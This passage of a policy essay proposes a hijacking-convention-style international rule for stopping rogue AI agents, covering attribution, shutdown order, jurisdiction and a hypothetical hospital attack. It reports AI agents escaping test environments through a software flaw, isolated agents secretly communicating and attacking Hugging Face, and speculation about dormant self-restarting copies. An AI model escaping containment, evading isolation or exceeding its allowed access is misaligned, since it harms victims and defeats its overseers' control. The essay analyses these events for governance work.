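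In the defence ministry example, the chance that the rival had ordered the intrusion was still 60 per cent after a prompt warning. To bring that below 10 per cent, the victim would need further evidence at least 13.5 times as likely to appear after an accident as after an attack. A developer's published report would probably not be enough, since an attacker could arrange for one to be published. Matching logs that the victim's own investigators had examined might be enough.

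## What a hijacking-style rule for AI agents would have to say

A hijacking-style rule would require a country to stop any rogue AI agent running on its territory, regardless of who sent it. The country would also have to preserve the evidence and help find out who was responsible. This version is an illustration based on the hijacking agreements, not a published proposal, though parts of it resemble existing proposals. The rule would work best for a limited accident involving a model that its developer can still switch off.

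| Hijacking agreements | Rule for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The offence is seizing an aircraft in flight by force or threat | The act is entering or damaging a computer system abroad without its owner's permission | Mostly, but it would also cover spying |
| The landing state returns the aircraft and lets the passengers go | The state where the agent runs stops it and returns the data it took | Partly, because data can be copied |
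| The state of registration can try the hijacker | The developer's state must make the developer cut the agent off | Only if the developer still controls the model |
| A state holding the suspect must extradite or prosecute | States shut down running copies, preserve evidence and investigate the people responsible | Partly, because there may be no crime |
| A hijacker may get asylum but not escape the prosecutors | No state may keep a captured agent for its own use | Weakly, because cheating is hard to detect |

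### Defining the act

The Hague Convention applied whatever the hijacker's motive. An AI rule would similarly have to apply before anyone knew who had sent the agent. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four exercises that show why. Officials, former officials and analysts played the US president's security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and require moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue agent would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, but they identified some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

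Stopping the agent is also worth doing in either case, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had broken in.

However, this definition would also cover espionage, which neither the United States nor China is likely to give up. Exempting agents sent by governments would bring back the problem of attribution, since a country would have to know who had sent an agent before deciding whether to stop it. One solution would be to require each government to help stop any agent that it did not acknowledge as its own. A government that falsely denied sending an agent would then have to either help shut down its own operation or refuse and look guilty.

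### Stopping the agent and returning the data

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone can halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, and intervening at only one is not sufficient. If the developer stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If a hosting company shuts down the program, someone may restart it elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

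The rule would therefore have to specify the order of steps, such as disconnecting the agent from the network, copying its logs, and only then shutting it down. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none specified such an order or fully specified what to preserve.

Returning stolen data is harder than returning an aircraft. Cuba had to give up the American Electra to return it in 1961, but a government can return a hospital's records and keep a copy. The rule would therefore also have to require deletion, which outsiders could not easily check.

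A duty to stop an agent also assumes that someone can stop it. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody had stopped the system. Where stopping the system was possible in principle, agentic systems usually lacked the technical means, while most other kinds of system lacked anyone with clear legal authority to do it. A treaty could grant legal authority, but it could not supply the technical means. Police could already arrest a hijacker at an airport, so the Hague Convention did not have this problem.

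### The developer's state

Every airliner has a state of registration, but AI agents have no equivalent register. The developer's state is a reasonable substitute when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off the agent's access.

This does not work for a model that anyone can download. A Chinese developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer in Brazil. The Hague Convention's rule for leased aircraft, which also gives jurisdiction to the operator's home state, suggests a partial answer. The main duties for a downloaded model could likewise fall on the state of the company or person running it.

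Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the original provider's legal duties. Perez points out that the duty to act can then pass to a company less able to stop the system. A better rule would leave the original developer responsible for whatever it could still control.

### Investigating the people responsible

The duty to extradite or prosecute applies only when a government has a suspect. After an accident with an AI agent, there may be no one in custody, and the people responsible may be engineers who set up a test badly without breaking any law. Few governments would hand those engineers over to a rival.

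A closer equivalent would require the developer's state either to give its evidence to the harmed country or to investigate the accident itself and report its findings. As under the Hague Convention, a government could protect its own people but could not ignore the case. The rule would also have a similar weakness, since the state's own investigation could end in only mild criticism of the company.

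Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says states arguably already have a duty under international law to try to prevent or reduce harm abroad from agents developed or deployed on their territory, even when a malfunction causes it. But it notes that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that no central body enforces international law. A specific duty to investigate would at least be easier to check than this general duty of care.

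### Keeping a captured agent

Most hijackers were of little use to the governments that received them. A captured AI agent could be much more valuable, depending on where its model runs. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the captor gets only the agent's program, its logs and whatever it stole. Even these might reveal an unknown software flaw like the one OpenAI's models used to escape their test. If the agent carries a copy of the model, the captor might obtain one of a rival's most advanced products.

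A complete ban on keeping captured rogue agents would make it harder to defend against them. In the exercises described by Smith and colleagues, some players wanted to capture and study versions of the rogue agent. The rule could let the captor keep a sealed copy for evidence and defensive research, but require it to report software flaws to those who could fix them and to delete the copy by a set date. Xiao has suggested that the United States and China notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. Even with these conditions, a government that researches how to block an attack also learns how to carry one out.

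In the illustrative model of hijacking, sheltering a hijacker benefited a state by 2 and harmed the other by 5, so both could gain from an agreement. Suppose that keeping a captured agent is worth 6 and still harms the other state by 5. If both states keep agents, each ends up with +1, compared with 0 if both give them up, so neither has a reason to agree to a ban. These numbers are invented, but a ban would probably be weakest for the most capable agents, because they are the most valuable to keep, and those are the agents for which it would matter most.

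### A hospital in a third country

Suppose a company in state A is testing an agent. The agent escapes and uses a stolen account to rent servers in state B. From there it scrambles the medication records of a hospital in state C. The model itself is still running on the company's servers in A.

The hospital disconnects its computers and alerts C's government, which can see that the attack is coming from B but not who is behind it. Voluntary United Nations norms already cover part of the response. C should promptly notify B, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C*. B should then respond to appropriate requests to mitigate "malicious" activity from its territory against another state's critical infrastructure, according to ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report*. B could argue that an accident is not malicious. B also has no duty to look for such activity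 in advance, according to an interpretation in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies.

A hijacking-style rule would make B's duty binding and extend it to accidents. B would have to act on C's request alone, if C supplied the servers' addresses and the times of the attack. With patients in danger, B should have perhaps two hours to disconnect the servers. By comparison, Perez notes that the EU's AI Act gives companies two to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authorities.

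B would also have to confirm that the request came from C's government, since an impostor could fake one to shut down a legitimate business. Disconnecting the servers before shutting them down would limit the damage from a mistake, because B could reconnect them.

The logs in B show that the agent's program has been sending requests to a model in A. B tells both A and C. A must then make the company cut off the agent, search for other copies and preserve its records. If the company had noticed the escape first, A would have had to warn B and C without waiting for a request. Afterwards, A would investigate the company and report to C, and B would return the hospital's data and delete its own copy.

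A may first need a new law. South Korea already lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The United States had no comparable AI law when Perez wrote in October 2026. US export controls on two Anthropic models were a poor substitute for the power to stop a running agent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

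The rule would help much less if B refused to act or had never accepted it. C might then be tempted to break into the servers in B to stop the agent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that containing an agent across borders will require countries either to coordinate or to violate other countries' sovereignty. A could also do little if the agent had downloaded a model and was running it entirely in B. If A and C were the United States and China, their incident channel would not include B.

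Stopping the agent would also not compensate patients whose treatment was delayed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability rules tied to national territory are increasingly inadequate for harm from AI, and looks for alternatives in fields such as nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. The hijacking conventions offer no model for compensation, since they dealt with aircraft and suspects and left it to other law.

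### Copies, deterrence and scale

Unlike a hijacked airliner, which is in one place and eventually runs out of fuel, an AI agent may be running in many places at once. Perez reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during the July test, and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Gruetzemacher warns that a system working against human control might also leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once governments relaxed their restrictions. If one country failed to find a copy, that could undo every other country's work.

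The Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008, shows how hard it is to organise a response to software that has spread to many places. Containing it needed antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. They cooperated voluntarily, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Perez finds that the law still does not require companies whose services support the same AI agent to cooperate in stopping it.

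Prison cannot deter an AI agent as it can a person, but penalties could make developers more careful. Gruetzemacher also suggests that a system planning to take control might hesitate if strong defences made success uncertain. That is speculative, and such deterrence would not have prevented the accidents of 2026, in which models pursued test tasks recklessly.

Passenger screening was probably the most effective anti-hijacking measure of 1973. The closest AI equivalent is making sure that agents cannot escape their test environments. Each government can require that of its own companies without waiting for a rival to act.

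Governments also had hundreds of hijackings to learn from as they drew up one treaty after another, and each hijacking put a limited number of people at risk. The AI incidents of 2026 have given governments several fairly harmless cases, but the next might be far larger. In the second half of the exercises described by Smith and colleagues, agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

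A rule designed for the hospital case would be inadequate for that kind of emergency. For the most extreme cases, Gruetzemacher considers shutting down power supplies despite catastrophic side effects, and a government is unlikely to do that just because another asks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more hopeful hypothetical, in which a rogue AI's cyberattack kills hundreds of people, countries manage to delete every copy of the AI, and the United States and China then agree to limit the training of new models. The scenario assumes that countries can find all the copies and work together to delete them, which is what a hijacking-style rule would have to achieve.

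### Doubts about Cold War comparisons

Sullivan thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control has some merit but lists several differences besides the difficulty of verification. The same AI model can have civilian and military uses. The dangers come from terrorists and misaligned AI as well as from states. In the United States, competing private companies lead AI development. Experts also disagree widely about how capable AI will become.

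Some of these differences make hijacking a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Most hijackers did not work for a government, and the conventions protected civil aircraft, many of which belonged to private companies. The other differences weaken both comparisons. Governments in 1970 knew roughly what a hijacker with an airliner could do, and they did not worry that a rule against hijacking would slow their most important industry.

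In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) oppose aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. They reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former American official, for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. They also consider the analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for now. They propose that technical experts meet regularly to compare ways of testing and controlling models, and possibly commit to contacting each other between meetings if something urgent happens.

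Their main example is a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. One badly matched meeting is weak evidence against a binding rule, but it does support their advice about whom to send. So does the history of the hijacking conventions, on which mid-level officials and lawyers did most of the American work. The two writers still see some value in Cold War precedents. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) called American and Soviet cooperation on verifying arms control instructive, though "not completely analogous".

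### Contact points, definitions and joint testing

Like the incident channel, Xiao's emergency contact points and the "AI red phone" that the Center for American Progress proposed would carry messages without obliging either government to act on them. The Center acknowledges that hotlines between the United States and China have a mixed record.

The 1961 exchange of aircraft shows what such a connection might achieve at first. One government could warn the other about an escaped agent and later get a similar warning in return, without either side promising to continue. MacCarthy and Schonander favour this kind of cooperation, in which each side acts for its own reasons and makes no formal trade.

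Shared definitions would be a step toward an agreement as precise as the 1973 accord. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to agree on a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and expand it later. But its definition is meant to identify threats serious enough to justify slowing AI development, a much larger concession than trying or returning a hijacker. Reporting rules like those the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian expected in November would be closer to the accord, particularly if they set deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

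Joint testing resembles airport screening more than it resembles any of the hijacking agreements, because it is meant to find dangers before they cause harm. The Center proposes a working group to explore a Chinese suggestion for joint tests of dangerous capabilities. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, recommends that engineers first agree on how to measure those capabilities, and argues that civil aviation became safe in this way. Unlike searching passengers, which does not reveal how to build an airliner, testing a rival's model could reveal a good deal about what it can do. Governments might therefore begin by comparing test methods on older or publicly available models.

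The UN norms are the closest of these to the Hague Convention. They apply to many countries, and under them a government should act against harmful activity on its territory even if someone else is responsible for it. In 2015 a group of government experts proposed the norm on requests for help, according to *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure* (2021), a study by the UN research institute UNIDIR. To deal with AI agents as the Hague Convention dealt with hijackers, governments would have to make the norm binding, extend it to accidents and add a duty to investigate.
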